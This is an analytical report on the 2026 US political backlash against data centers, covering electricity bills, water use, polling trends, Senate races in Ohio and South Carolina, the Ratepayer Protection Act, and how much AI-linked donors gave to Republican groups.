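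Neither argument is conclusive for Ohio or Pennsylvania. The Berkeley data end before PJM's higher capacity charges reached customers, and a statewide average can hide a shift in costs from businesses to households. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors reported in December 2024 that the industry was paying its full share of costs. They also estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

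The complaint about bills is therefore strong in the PJM region, where supply has not kept up with expected demand, but weaker for the country as a whole.

### Water, noise and land

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers remove the heat by evaporating water. Others use air or a sealed loop of coolant. These methods use little water on site but usually need more electricity, and the power plants that supply it may also use water.

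Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day. That was roughly 0.1 percent of the around 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems supply. Generating their electricity took about 12 times as much water as they used on site.

Virginia's auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more. Data centers' total water use nationwide is small, but one large site with evaporative cooling could strain a small town's supply. Residents can't judge that risk unless the developer tells them how it will cool the building.

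About 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but most planned ones are in rural areas, according to a Pew analysis cited in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Many of the new projects would therefore put industrial buildings in places that have had few of them. Data centers' cooling equipment runs day and night. Virginia's auditors found that the constant noise bothered some nearby residents, though it was generally too quiet to damage hearing.

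### Tax breaks, jobs and secrecy

Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Companies replace their servers every few years, so they can benefit repeatedly. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in fiscal 2023. Supporters argue that developers would otherwise build elsewhere. That may be true of any one state, but it also means that states are competing to give up revenue. Nearly 75 percent of Oregon voters opposed tax breaks for data centers in a DHM Research poll that VanderHart (2026) reported in August.

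President Trump defended data centers on August 19, saying that "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes. He is right about the taxes in some places. The auditors found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities where the industry is established. A county can therefore gain revenue from a project even if the state loses sales tax on it.

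Trump's claim about jobs is true mainly of construction. The Virginia auditors put the workforce at about 1,500 at the peak of construction, but a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs only about 50 people full time once it is finished.

Developers often negotiate with local officials under nondisclosure agreements. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, developers argue that openness would tip off competitors and affect talks over tax incentives. The institute recommends that local governments demand information before considering an application. The developers' concerns are plausible, especially before a company has bought its land, but they don't justify withholding a project's expected water and power use from residents before officials vote.

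### What the polls measured

Two pollsters repeated their questions often enough to show a trend. Embold asked voters about a data center near where they live, and Change Research asked about building data centers in their local area.

| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 51% | 26% |
| Embold for Heatmap | August 2025 | 43% | 42% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 36% | 52% |
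| Change Research | April 2026 | 25–26% | 65% |
| Embold for Heatmap | May 2026 | 21% | 71% |
| Embold for Heatmap | August 2026 | 15% | 75% |

Change Research published its own results in *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), and Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026) reports the first two Heatmap surveys. Embold surveyed 2,045 registered voters for the third on August 8–13, so NationofChange is slightly imprecise when it describes the results as the views of "Americans."

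Reports also differed on the size of the change. NationofChange reported a swing of 33 points, while Cooper (2026), in the liberal opinion column *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy*, reported 61. Both figures are correct, because opposition rose by 33 points and support fell by 28, moving the gap between them by 61.

Other pollsters found majorities against local construction, though their size depended partly on the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71 percent of respondents to a March 2026 Gallup poll opposed an AI data center in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) reported that 65 percent of 1,000 respondents were opposed and 11 percent were in favor. About a quarter neither supported nor opposed construction,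 and offering a neutral answer usually lowers both support and opposition.

Mentioning AI in the question increased opposition to data centers only modestly. Change Research found that 55 percent of respondents opposed building them nationally when the question mentioned AI, compared with 51 percent when it did not. The wording hardly affected opposition to building them locally.

In June, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,531 people whether building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing. Volcovici and Lange report that 33 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Someone who disagreed could still want data centers built more slowly, so the question did not measure opposition to data centers themselves.

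A CNN poll in September found that more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). That figure does not measure opposition to data centers.

In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed building them in their own community. Because the gap is small, most opponents evidently did not just want the buildings put somewhere else, as neighbors who resist a project are often accused of wanting. Few had direct experience of data centers, since only 8 percent of opponents lived near one, according to Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*.

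Pollsters disagree about what changed people's minds. Mike Greenfield, Embold's chief executive, told Pluribus News that the opposition was "mostly about energy costs." But Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular* reports that when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, or other environmental effects, and only about one in five mentioned higher costs. The categories overlap, since a person worried about energy use may also be worried about their energy bill.

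AI executives and senior Republicans told Axios that data centers had become a proxy for people's feelings about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its summer survey of 1,320 adult citizens, 61 percent opposed local data centers, up 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at 39 percent. If opposition to data centers only reflected feelings about AI, both figures should have risen.

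Broad opposition did not necessarily make data centers decisive in an election. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) reported that only 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far fewer than chose the cost of living or jobs. A candidate who talked about data centers and electricity bills together could also reach voters whose main concern was the cost of living.

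The issue also divided Republican politicians from their voters. In the UMass survey, Republicans opposed a local data center by 52 percent to 18. Trump was promoting construction, but even the strongest supporters of his movement were opposed, by 42 percent to 25.

### Cognetti and Shapiro in Pennsylvania

In late July Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, began running a television ad about data centers in her campaign against Representative Rob Bresnahan, a first-term Republican. Developers were planning several complexes and high-voltage power lines in the district, and some of their disputes with communities had reached the courts.

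*Democrat's TV ad targets data centers in drive to oust Republican* (Levy, 2026) describes the 30-second ad, in which Cognetti compares data centers to the coal and gas companies that profited from the region and left others to clean up. She tells technology companies to "get out" unless they pay their own way, accept no tax breaks, stop hiding behind nondisclosure agreements, protect the water and hire local union workers.

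Cognetti therefore wanted conditions on data centers, not a ban. Her campaign spent about $200,000 on the first two weeks, a modest sum for one of the Democrats' best chances to gain a House seat. Bresnahan was hard to portray as a defender of the developers because in June he had introduced a bill to limit companies' right to sue when a local government rejects a data center. The bill had no cosponsors and had not left committee.

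Shapiro also changed his position. In June 2025 he had welcomed Amazon's plan to invest at least $20 billion in data centers in Pennsylvania. On August 18, 2026, he signed an executive order imposing "strict guardrails" on their development, Axios reported. He was running for reelection and was a possible 2028 presidential candidate.

Shapiro had been fighting PJM over electricity prices since 2024, so his concern about costs was not new, but politics may explain the timing. In a poll taken that week, six in ten likely Pennsylvania voters opposed building AI data centers in the United States, as did eight in ten of the youngest, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026).

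### Brown against Husted in Ohio

The issue played a much larger role in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who lost his seat to Bernie Moreno in 2024, was running against Jon Husted, a former lieutenant governor whom DeWine had appointed to the Senate. On July 20 Brown released two ads about data centers (Parks, 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*). By mid-August he had spent millions of dollars on a summer campaign calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," a description from a March Cleveland.com article.

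Brown had some basis for the attack. As lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, Husted welcomed data centers and strongly supported the state's sales tax exemption. Trau (2026), in *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*, found that Husted had helped bring them to Ohio.

Brown's details are less reliable. He called Husted the "point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers and $2.5 billion in tax subsidies, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Ohio has a little over 200 data centers, so his count probably includes some that opened before Husted became lieutenant governor. Brown's campaign manager also blamed Husted for "skyrocketing utility rates." Husted supported an industry that adds to electricity demand, but PJM's auction price depends on supply and demand across the whole region.

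Brown had also changed his position. About a decade earlier, when the tax exemption cost the state less, he had celebrated Amazon Web Services' investment in central Ohio. Husted's campaign and Senate Leadership Fund both used this against him. Democrats in general had been slow to criticize an industry that employed many union construction workers.

Sen. Jon Husted had begun to change his position on data centers before the summer ads. In March he attended a White House event at which technology companies committed to pay for their data centers' power needs, according to his *Husted attends roundtable with president on lowering energy costs* (2026). By late July he opposed giving the tax exemption to new projects and was saying of the companies, "They've earned that backlash." He had also introduced a Senate bill to protect other customers from data centers' power costs.

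Other Ohio politicians made similar shifts. DeWine paused new tax exemptions in May. By August, both candidates to succeed him wanted to halt projects until developers met certain conditions. Republican Vivek Ramaswamy promised an order stopping approvals until the legislature acted, and Democrat Amy Acton proposed a moratorium. Husted's record was a bigger problem for him than his current position.

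### "Ohio Data Center Risk"

On August 19 Axios reported on a private memo that the NRSC had sent to leading AI companies under the heading "Ohio Data Center Risk." The memo was dated August 18, the day of Shapiro's order and one day after Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in an OpenAI data center in Pike County, Ohio.

The NRSC told the companies that Husted and Brown were in a "dead heat" and that data centers were the new problem in the race. It said Brown had made data centers the centerpiece of his campaign "because it works." ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) quoted the committee as calling them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

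The "dead heat" came from the party's private polling. A Fox News poll published the week before had Brown ahead by 8 points. None of this establishes how many votes Husted was losing over data centers, and the committee had reasons to emphasize the issue. Blaming an unpopular industry is more comfortable for a party than blaming its candidate or its president, and it gave the companies a motive to act.

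The NRSC asked the companies to improve the public image of data centers. It wrote that campaigns and party committees could not repair the "toxic brand" of an entire industry, so the companies would have to explain to Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." It predicted that the issue would keep dominating the race until they did.

It also predicted longer-term damage to the companies' own business. If Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one." If the issue was still as potent in November, elected officials would treat Ohio as a reason to oppose data centers, and the campaign against the centers would spread far beyond the state. The campaign was already spreading beyond Ohio, since Cognetti had been advertising on the issue for three weeks.

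The NRSC also suggested that Republicans allow data centers only where residents vote to approve them and the companies pay for their own power and water. It claimed that Americans overwhelmingly prefer a Republican with this position to a Democrat who would stop all construction and cause the United States to lose the AI race to China (quoted in Downs, 2026, *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?*).

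That comparison was designed to favor the Republican, and it doesn't describe the Ohio race well. Brown's spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether data centers are built in their communities, which is close to the position the NRSC recommended to Republicans.

A week later, the advocacy group Climate Power urged Democrats to accuse Trump and Republicans of giving data centers a "blank check," according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The group recommended that companies pay their own way, use clean energy and give communities a real say. Apart from clean energy, strategists for the two parties recommended much the same policy, though each side blamed the other for the problem.

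Brown's campaign manager said Husted was "begging" his corporate friends to "bail out his failing campaign." That implies a request for money, but Axios, ABC News and Downs do not report one, and the passages they quote contain no appeal for donations. They quote only parts of the memo, so the NRSC could have asked for money elsewhere in it or in a private conversation. Raising money is one of the NRSC's main jobs, and a warning that Husted's defeat would damage the companies' business could encourage executives to donate without being asked.

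The help the NRSC did request was also easier for companies to provide than a donation. Unlike a gift to the NRSC, it could come from a company's treasury, and companies can generally spend as much as they like on ads that praise data centers without mentioning a candidate. They would not normally have to report those ads to the FEC, and the ban on contributions by federal contractors would not ordinarily apply.

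## How the industry and Republicans responded, August to October 2026

On August 19, 2026, Axios reported that the NRSC had warned companies they would have to repair the image of data centers themselves. On August 31, Build American AI announced a campaign to do that in several states. Senate Republicans spent September promoting a bill on electricity costs. By the end of October, groups favoring AI had spent millions of dollars on a close Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat was attacking her opponent for supporting data centers.

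### Build American AI's campaign

Build American AI, the dark money nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, told Axios it would begin its campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It planned to pay for advertising, grassroots organizing, research and publicity, and to expand as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The group had about $50 million in cash but promised only "millions" for the battleground states.

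People in all three states were already arguing about data centers. Sludge reported that a possible moratorium had come up in both parties' primaries for governor in Kansas. Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in Ohio. In Wisconsin, OpenAI was planning a $15 billion site at Port Washington, and data centers were a major issue in the governor's race.

As a 501(c)(4), the group could take company treasury money for this work without naming the donors. Sludge linked the group to Leading the Future's main donors, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, was once a vice president at Targeted Victory, the consulting firm run by the network's Republican strategist.

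Build American AI also announced a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose state and federal candidates. If the nonprofit supplied the super PAC's money, the original donors would stay hidden. The group said in August that it was focusing on issues, not particular races.

The group said data centers should benefit communities first, and it offered Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had paused new grid approvals pending an audit and was requiring companies to pay for their own infrastructure, yet the group called his approach the right balance. Georgia still offered data centers tax exemptions. The industry's advocates had evidently accepted that companies should pay for their power, but the choice of Georgia suggests they were less willing to give up tax breaks.

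President Trump was harsher in a social media post quoted in TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. He wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor," and that those that wanted jobs and lower taxes should "let Data Reign." The NRSC had just advised Republicans to let residents vote on each project, which is hard to reconcile with insulting residents who vote no. Some Republicans were openly criticizing the industry by then. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's nominee for governor of Ohio, said it had "badly failed to earn the trust" of Ohioans, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

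The industry had run persuasion campaigns before the NRSC asked for them. *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) described technology companies and lobbyists spending millions on favorable ads after candidates won elections by opposing data centers. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, had been setting up advocacy groups since 2024 and had them in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects. Sludge found that the groups' ads in five states had drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

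The claim in those ads that data centers across the nation "are paying their own energy costs" is too broad. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Sludge that in most cases brought to regulators, the companies were not covering the cost of new power plants. PJM's higher capacity charges support his point.

There is also little sign that the ads worked. Support for nearby data centers fell sharply in the year to August 2026, while the trade association's groups were already advertising. Support might have fallen further without the ads, but Build American AI was spending more on a method with a poor record.

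### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Jon Husted introduced his bill on July 16, four days before Sherrod Brown released his two data center ads. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the House version. The bill would have written into law parts of Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise from March that companies would pay for the power their data centers need.

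The U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) sets a standard for new contracts with data centers that use at least 100 megawatts at a single site. A utility that followed the standard would charge the data center the full cost of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment needed to serve it. The data center would have to provide money or financial guarantees before the utility built anything.

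Under the standard, the company would also remain responsible for the cost of equipment built for its data center if it left. For example, a utility might spend $200 million on lines and a substation for one data center and plan to recover the money over 30 years. Without the standard, the utility's other customers could end up paying most of the bill if the data center closed after five years.

The bill would not have required states to adopt the standard, however. It would have added the standard to a 1978 law that lists standards for state regulators to consider. Regulators would have had a year to begin considering it and two years to decide, and they could have rejected it. The bill also exempted any utility for which a state had already adopted or formally considered a comparable rule. Ohio's 2025 rule for AEP Ohio might have exempted that utility.

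The standard also did not address the higher prices from PJM's capacity auctions, which are the main way data centers have raised bills in Ohio. It covered the cost of equipment built for a particular customer.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52–0 in July, and the full House passed it 417–3 on September 16. The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and asked the Senate to pass his own mandatory bill instead. Husted's Ohio colleague Bernie Moreno then blocked Heinrich's request, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

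On September 30 a motion to take up the House bill failed in the Senate, 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted yes: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Senators then left Washington to campaign.

Critics said the bill let Republicans look tough without forcing companies to pay. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called it "toothless" in one speech, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), and "a fraud" in remarks quoted in the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Heinrich's alternative would have directed federal energy regulators to write binding rules making large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted's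 Campaign*, from the liberal outlet Talking Points Memo, presented the bill as a way to help Husted's campaign.

Analysts with no obvious stake in the Ohio race also expected the ratepayer protection bill to change little. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought it would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as states adopted special rates for very large customers (quoted in Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

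Supporters said the bill would make every state confront the question, and that something was better than nothing. Husted called it the only option left that could "lower electricity prices." That was an exaggeration, since the standard could at most have prevented some future increases. He had also told the Senate that if people thought every new data center raised their bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground. He was thus partly promoting the bill as a way to keep data centers acceptable to the public, which is more consistent with his earlier record than Brown's ads or his own recent criticism of the companies might suggest.

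The critics were right that the bill was weak, but calling it "fraud" goes too far. Almost every House Democrat who voted supported it, including Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, who also favored a national moratorium on data centers.

Microsoft and Google endorsed an early House version of the Ratepayer Protection Act that applied to any customer using 100 megawatts or more, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026). The Data Center Coalition also supported that version, but complained when the committee limited the bill to data centers. Steelmakers welcomed the change. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation agreed with the coalition that a steel mill and a data center placing the same demand on the grid should face the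 same rule. Their objection is reasonable, and accepting it would have broadened the bill without weakening it.

Both parties also had electoral motives. Democrats knew that a new law would give Husted an achievement to advertise in a race that could decide control of the Senate. Republicans could have tested the Democrats' sincerity by letting Heinrich's bill through, but Moreno blocked it.

### "Data Center Darline"

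Some Republicans wanted the party to spend the money it had raised from technology companies. In August, an unnamed operative quoted in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) complained that party groups had been collecting this money for months while holding back help for candidates under attack. The operative singled out the NRSC, asking, "What are they waiting for?"

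AI groups made their largest effort for any one candidate in South Carolina. Darline Graham had entered the Senate in July to fill her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat, and she won the Republican nomination on August 25. In a debate that month she said, "We need to build data centers." But 13 South Carolina counties had imposed data center moratoriums since January, six of them in September, according to *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026).

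Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, built her attack around the nickname "Data Center Darline." Her campaign's website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), included clips of Graham's remarks and listed the AI investors behind a super PAC supporting Graham. It also featured a $2.8 billion computing center in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court over what they called a lack of public review.

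By linking the two issues, Andrews could describe a local dispute as a question of whom Senator Graham worked for, and could use the industry's support as an argument against the senator. Each time an AI group bought another ad, Andrews had a new spending figure to cite.

Some of the attacks were inaccurate. According to the website, one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill giving data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. The site linked to an article about the 2025 tax law, which Congress passed a year before she took office. She may have endorsed the law later, but she couldn't have voted for it in the Senate.

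Government That Works PAC, which Rouhandeh described as a dark money group supporting Democrats, ran an ad saying that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign." Four technology companies or their executives gave only $34,116 directly to her campaign, according to Citation Needed. The millions went to ads by outside groups, which her campaign could not legally control.

A New York Times/Siena poll released on October 28 showed the candidates tied at 48 percent in a state that usually elects Republicans easily. Trump held a rally for Graham the next day. Andrews won, WSOC-TV reported in *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026).

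### $4.5 million or $2.3 million

Rouhandeh reported in Newsweek on October 30 that AI booster groups had spent $4.5 million for Graham, more than three times as much as for any other candidate. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tracker of FEC filings, shows only $2.3 million for him through November 11, all from American Mission, Leading the Future's arm for Republican races.

The sources probably counted different groups. PaidForPolitics lists three committees on the industry's side, and Building the Future is not among them. If that super PAC spent about $2.2 million on Graham, the two figures agree.

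The national totals support this explanation. Rouhandeh put pro-AI spending for Republicans at $18.5 million, again $2.2 million more than the $16.3 million PaidForPolitics shows from American Mission. The missing group therefore seems to have spent on Graham and hardly any other Republican. The two counts end on different dates, so the match isn't proof.

Rouhandeh attributed the $4.5 million to third-quarter filings, which cover spending through September 30. If Building the Future explains the gap, those filings can't be the only source, because its ads began in mid-October. The Newsweek figure presumably includes the notices that groups file within 24 hours of late spending. In late September, Andrews's website put spending by American Mission, the pro-AI super PAC, at just over $1.1 million, so that group's total also roughly doubled in the last weeks of the race.

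Citation Needed reports that American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group, spent $924,286 to support Lindsey Graham before his death. Adding that to the money for his sister, Darline Graham, would still leave the total more than $1 million short of $4.5 million. A super PAC funded by solar entrepreneurs and venture capitalists also spent $1 million to help her, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*. That group attacks candidates who oppose clean energy, so its spending should not count as AI money.

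AI groups spent about $4.5 million for Graham, roughly half of it through American Mission. The spending on her brother suggests that these donors cared about the seat before data centers became an issue in the race.

### Spending on elections "for the first time"

On October 26 the New York Times reported that the data center industry was starting to spend on elections for the first time, and that its first goal was to elect Graham. Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026) quoted the article's opening paragraphs. The "first time" claim makes sense if it refers to a group created to elect supporters of data centers to federal office. Building the Future fits that description and began advertising that month.

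Companies and investors who profit from data centers had already been spending on elections. Leading the Future's arms had been spending on congressional races for months. Garcia (2026), in *Data center interests have put $30 million into Florida campaigns*, counted more than $30 million in data center money in Florida's state elections by mid-October. More than $6 million of that supported Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor. Republican legislative campaigns got more than $11 million and Democratic ones just over $1.3 million.

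Garcia's broad definition covers electric utilities, technology companies, and AI investors and developers. The three largest donors were all utilities, which want to sell power to data centers but also have many other reasons to give to the politicians who regulate them. Garcia's total therefore measures political spending by businesses that support data centers, whether or not data centers were the reason for it.

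### National totals

PaidForPolitics and Rouhandeh also give different national figures for independent expenditures. PaidForPolitics sorts groups by whether they want lighter or stronger AI regulation, while Rouhandeh sorts them by whether they are boosters or skeptics.

| Spending | PaidForPolitics, through November 11 | Rouhandeh, October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI groups, for Republicans | $16.3 million | $18.5 million |
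| Pro-AI groups, for Democrats | $11.5 million | $11 million |
| Pro-AI groups, against candidates | $8.2 million | Not given |
| Skeptic groups, for candidates | $25.3 million | $11 million |
| Skeptic groups, against candidates | $1.4 million | Nearly $10 million |

Much of the disagreement comes from Alex Bores's House primary in New York. All $8.2 million spent against him came from Think Big, and groups that want stronger regulation spent $15.0 million supporting him. Rouhandeh's figures seem to leave this race out. Without it, PaidForPolitics' total for what skeptic groups spent supporting candidates falls to $10.3 million, close to Rouhandeh's $11 million.

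The figures for attacks differ for another reason. Rouhandeh reported that skeptics had spent $9 million against Republicans, with Husted the largest target, and less than $1 million against Democrats. Among the skeptics, PaidForPolitics counts only the Public First network's three super PACs, so other groups presumably paid for most of those attacks. If so, adding the missing money gives roughly $38 million for the pro-AI groups and $35 million for the skeptics, a smaller gap than in either source.

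Skeptic groups helped candidates in both parties. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $18.9 million, and its Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, spent $7.9 million.

About 63 percent of the money that pro-AI groups spent supporting candidates went to Republicans, according to Rouhandeh's figures. This may be partly because Republicans in Congress were friendlier to data centers than Democrats were. On Newsweek's ratings, where 5 is the most favorable, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats averaged 1.97.

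Rouhandeh named Ritchie Torres of New York as the only Democrat with more than $1 million in pro-AI support. PaidForPolitics lists four: Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois with $1.4 million, and Torres, Melissa Bean of Illinois and Ben McAdams of Utah with $1.1 million each. Leading the Future's arms spent more in Democratic races ($19.7 million) than in Republican ones ($16.3 million) when the spending against Bores is included.

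Voters could not always tell what these groups wanted. The Texas Tribune found that AI super PACs used generic names and ran ads that did not mention AI. In South Carolina, the Democrats told voters where the money came from.

The companies' own PACs gave much less. According to PaidForPolitics, Google's PAC gave $893,000 to campaigns, Amazon's gave $859,000, Microsoft's $587,000 and Anthropic's $62,000. The four also gave a combined $2.2 million to other political committees.

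## What the three Republican groups received, October 2026

In an October 27 article for National Memo, Jesse Valentine described some of the biggest groups behind Republican Senate candidates as "bankrolled" by entities that want more data centers, and named Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the donors. The headline said the donors feared a data center backlash. A photograph of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran below it.

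National Memo is a liberal site with a section named after the Democratic strategists James Carville and Stan Greenberg. Its headline used the phrase "tech oligarchs" to describe the donors, as Salon's *Data center backlash is panicking tech oligarchs ahead of midterms* (2026) had in early September. National Memo's politics may explain its choice of words, but anyone can check the claim about money because the three groups must report their donors to the FEC.

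Donors tied to AI companies gave the three groups about $45 million, according to the most detailed count available. About 94 percent of that went to MAGA Inc., and one couple gave more than half of it.

### The known gifts

The count comes from Tech Influence Watch (formerly Follow the Crypto), a tracker run by Molly White of Citation Needed. According to its *About* page, the tracker covers companies that build or deploy AI models, companies that provide data center infrastructure, and funds that substantially back either. White also counts personal gifts from executives, senior employees and major investors that seem connected to their industry roles, and acknowledges making judgment calls about whom to include. The tracker relies on FEC data, so it leaves out nearly all state races and most dark money.

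Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries* page credits Senate Leadership Fund with $1.75 million and the NRSC with just under $1.08 million. It also lists $42 million under Donald Trump, because the tracker files MAGA Inc.'s money under his name. No candidate may accept gifts on that scale for a campaign. An April 2026 copy of the tracker's page on Andreessen Horowitz, from when the site was still called Follow the Crypto, shows how it files MAGA Inc.'s money.

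Of the $42 million, $25 million came from Greg and Anna Brockman, $6 million from people at Andreessen Horowitz, and $5 million from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity. The remaining $6 million presumably came from other donors on White's list, though some of it could have gone to another committee connected with Trump.

The table below includes Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through SpaceX. The tracker's AI figures evidently exclude him, since he gave Senate Leadership Fund $10 million, nearly six times the tracker's AI total for that group.

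| Recipient | Donor | Type of donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | Greg and Anna Brockman | Executive and spouse | $25 million | September 2025 |
| MAGA Inc. | People at Andreessen Horowitz | Investors | $6 million | By April 2026 |
| MAGA Inc. | Tools for Humanity | Company | $5 million | January 2025 |
| MAGA Inc. | Elon Musk | Executive | $5 million | By March 2026 |
| MAGA Inc. | Alex Karp of Palantir | Executive | $1 million | December 2024 |
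| Senate Leadership Fund | Elon Musk | Executive | $10 million | By March 2026 |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Two people at Andreessen Horowitz | Investors | $1.5 million | March 2026 |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Andreessen Horowitz or its people | Probably an investor | $250,000 | Probably 2025 |
| NRSC | Andreessen Horowitz's PAC and people | Company PAC and investors | $479,534 | By April 2026 |
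| NRSC | Other tracked donors | Company PACs and individuals | $600,200 | Probably by July 2026 |

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports the company gift and Musk's gift to MAGA Inc., and The Independent reported Karp's gift. *GOP's Outside-Money Edge Is Being Built by Billionaires, Oil, and Crypto* (Moore, 2026) reports Musk's gift to Senate Leadership Fund.

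The entire $1.75 million that the tracker lists for Senate Leadership Fund came from Andreessen Horowitz and people connected to it. In early April, Follow the Crypto showed $250,000 from the firm and its people. Two individual gifts of $750,000 appeared later, one of them dated March 19, according to Tech Influence Watch. The two donors are almost certainly Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because each had given about $42 million in total, including money for the firm's own PAC.

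Donors tied to the firm also supplied 44 percent of the NRSC's tracked money. A company PAC can give the NRSC at most $210,000 over two years, so at least $269,534 of their contributions must have come from individuals.

### OpenAI, Amazon and Meta

Tech Influence Watch's *Companies* page attributes 25 percent of $199 million in AI contributions, or just under $50 million, to OpenAI. "OpenAI" here means the Brockmans, a couple who gave almost exactly that amount to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. The company itself said in June that it had given nothing to any super PAC.

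Many customers did not care about the difference. *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (Everything PR News, 2026) reports that the couple's gifts set off a boycott called QuitGPT, whose organizers say 700,000 people have pledged to cancel ChatGPT.

Amazon's employee-funded PAC could give the NRSC no more than $210,000 over the cycle. It may also have given to the two super PACs, but not much. Together, it and three other technology companies' PACs gave $2.2 million to all committees other than campaigns. PaidForPolitics lists no PAC for Meta or OpenAI.

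The remaining possibility is that Amazon or Meta gave company money to the super PACs, but Public Citizen's figures through March 2026 suggest they gave these groups little, if anything. Big Tech and AI companies gave super PACs $60 million, of which $50.1 million went to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc., apparently including $5 million from Tools for Humanity. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $1.65 million to Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC allied with House Republican leaders. That leaves about $2 million for all other super PACs.

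Amazon and Meta together gave MAGA Inc. and Senate Leadership Fund at most about $3 million from their treasuries by the end of March, even if all the unexplained money was theirs. The true figure is probably far lower. Meta has spent much more on nonfederal super PACs, $65 million according to Public Citizen.

Sources also differ on whether some contributions are corporate or personal. Public Citizen lists the $50 million for Leading the Future as a corporate contribution from Andreessen Horowitz, while White's tracker attributes the same money to the firm's two founders.

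Valentine writes that the three groups "collectively received millions from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, and other major data center proponents." This is literally true if the groups got $25 million from the Brockmans and a few hundred thousand dollars from the PACs and employees of Amazon and Meta. But a reader is unlikely to guess those proportions, or that no known part of the $25 million came from a company that runs data centers.

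### How much of each group's budget

Public Citizen reported that MAGA Inc. had raised $342 million for the midterm cycle by the end of March 2026. The $42 million in the tracker is about 12 percent of that, and the Brockmans' gift is about 7 percent. These shares are slightly too high if the tracker includes gifts made after March.

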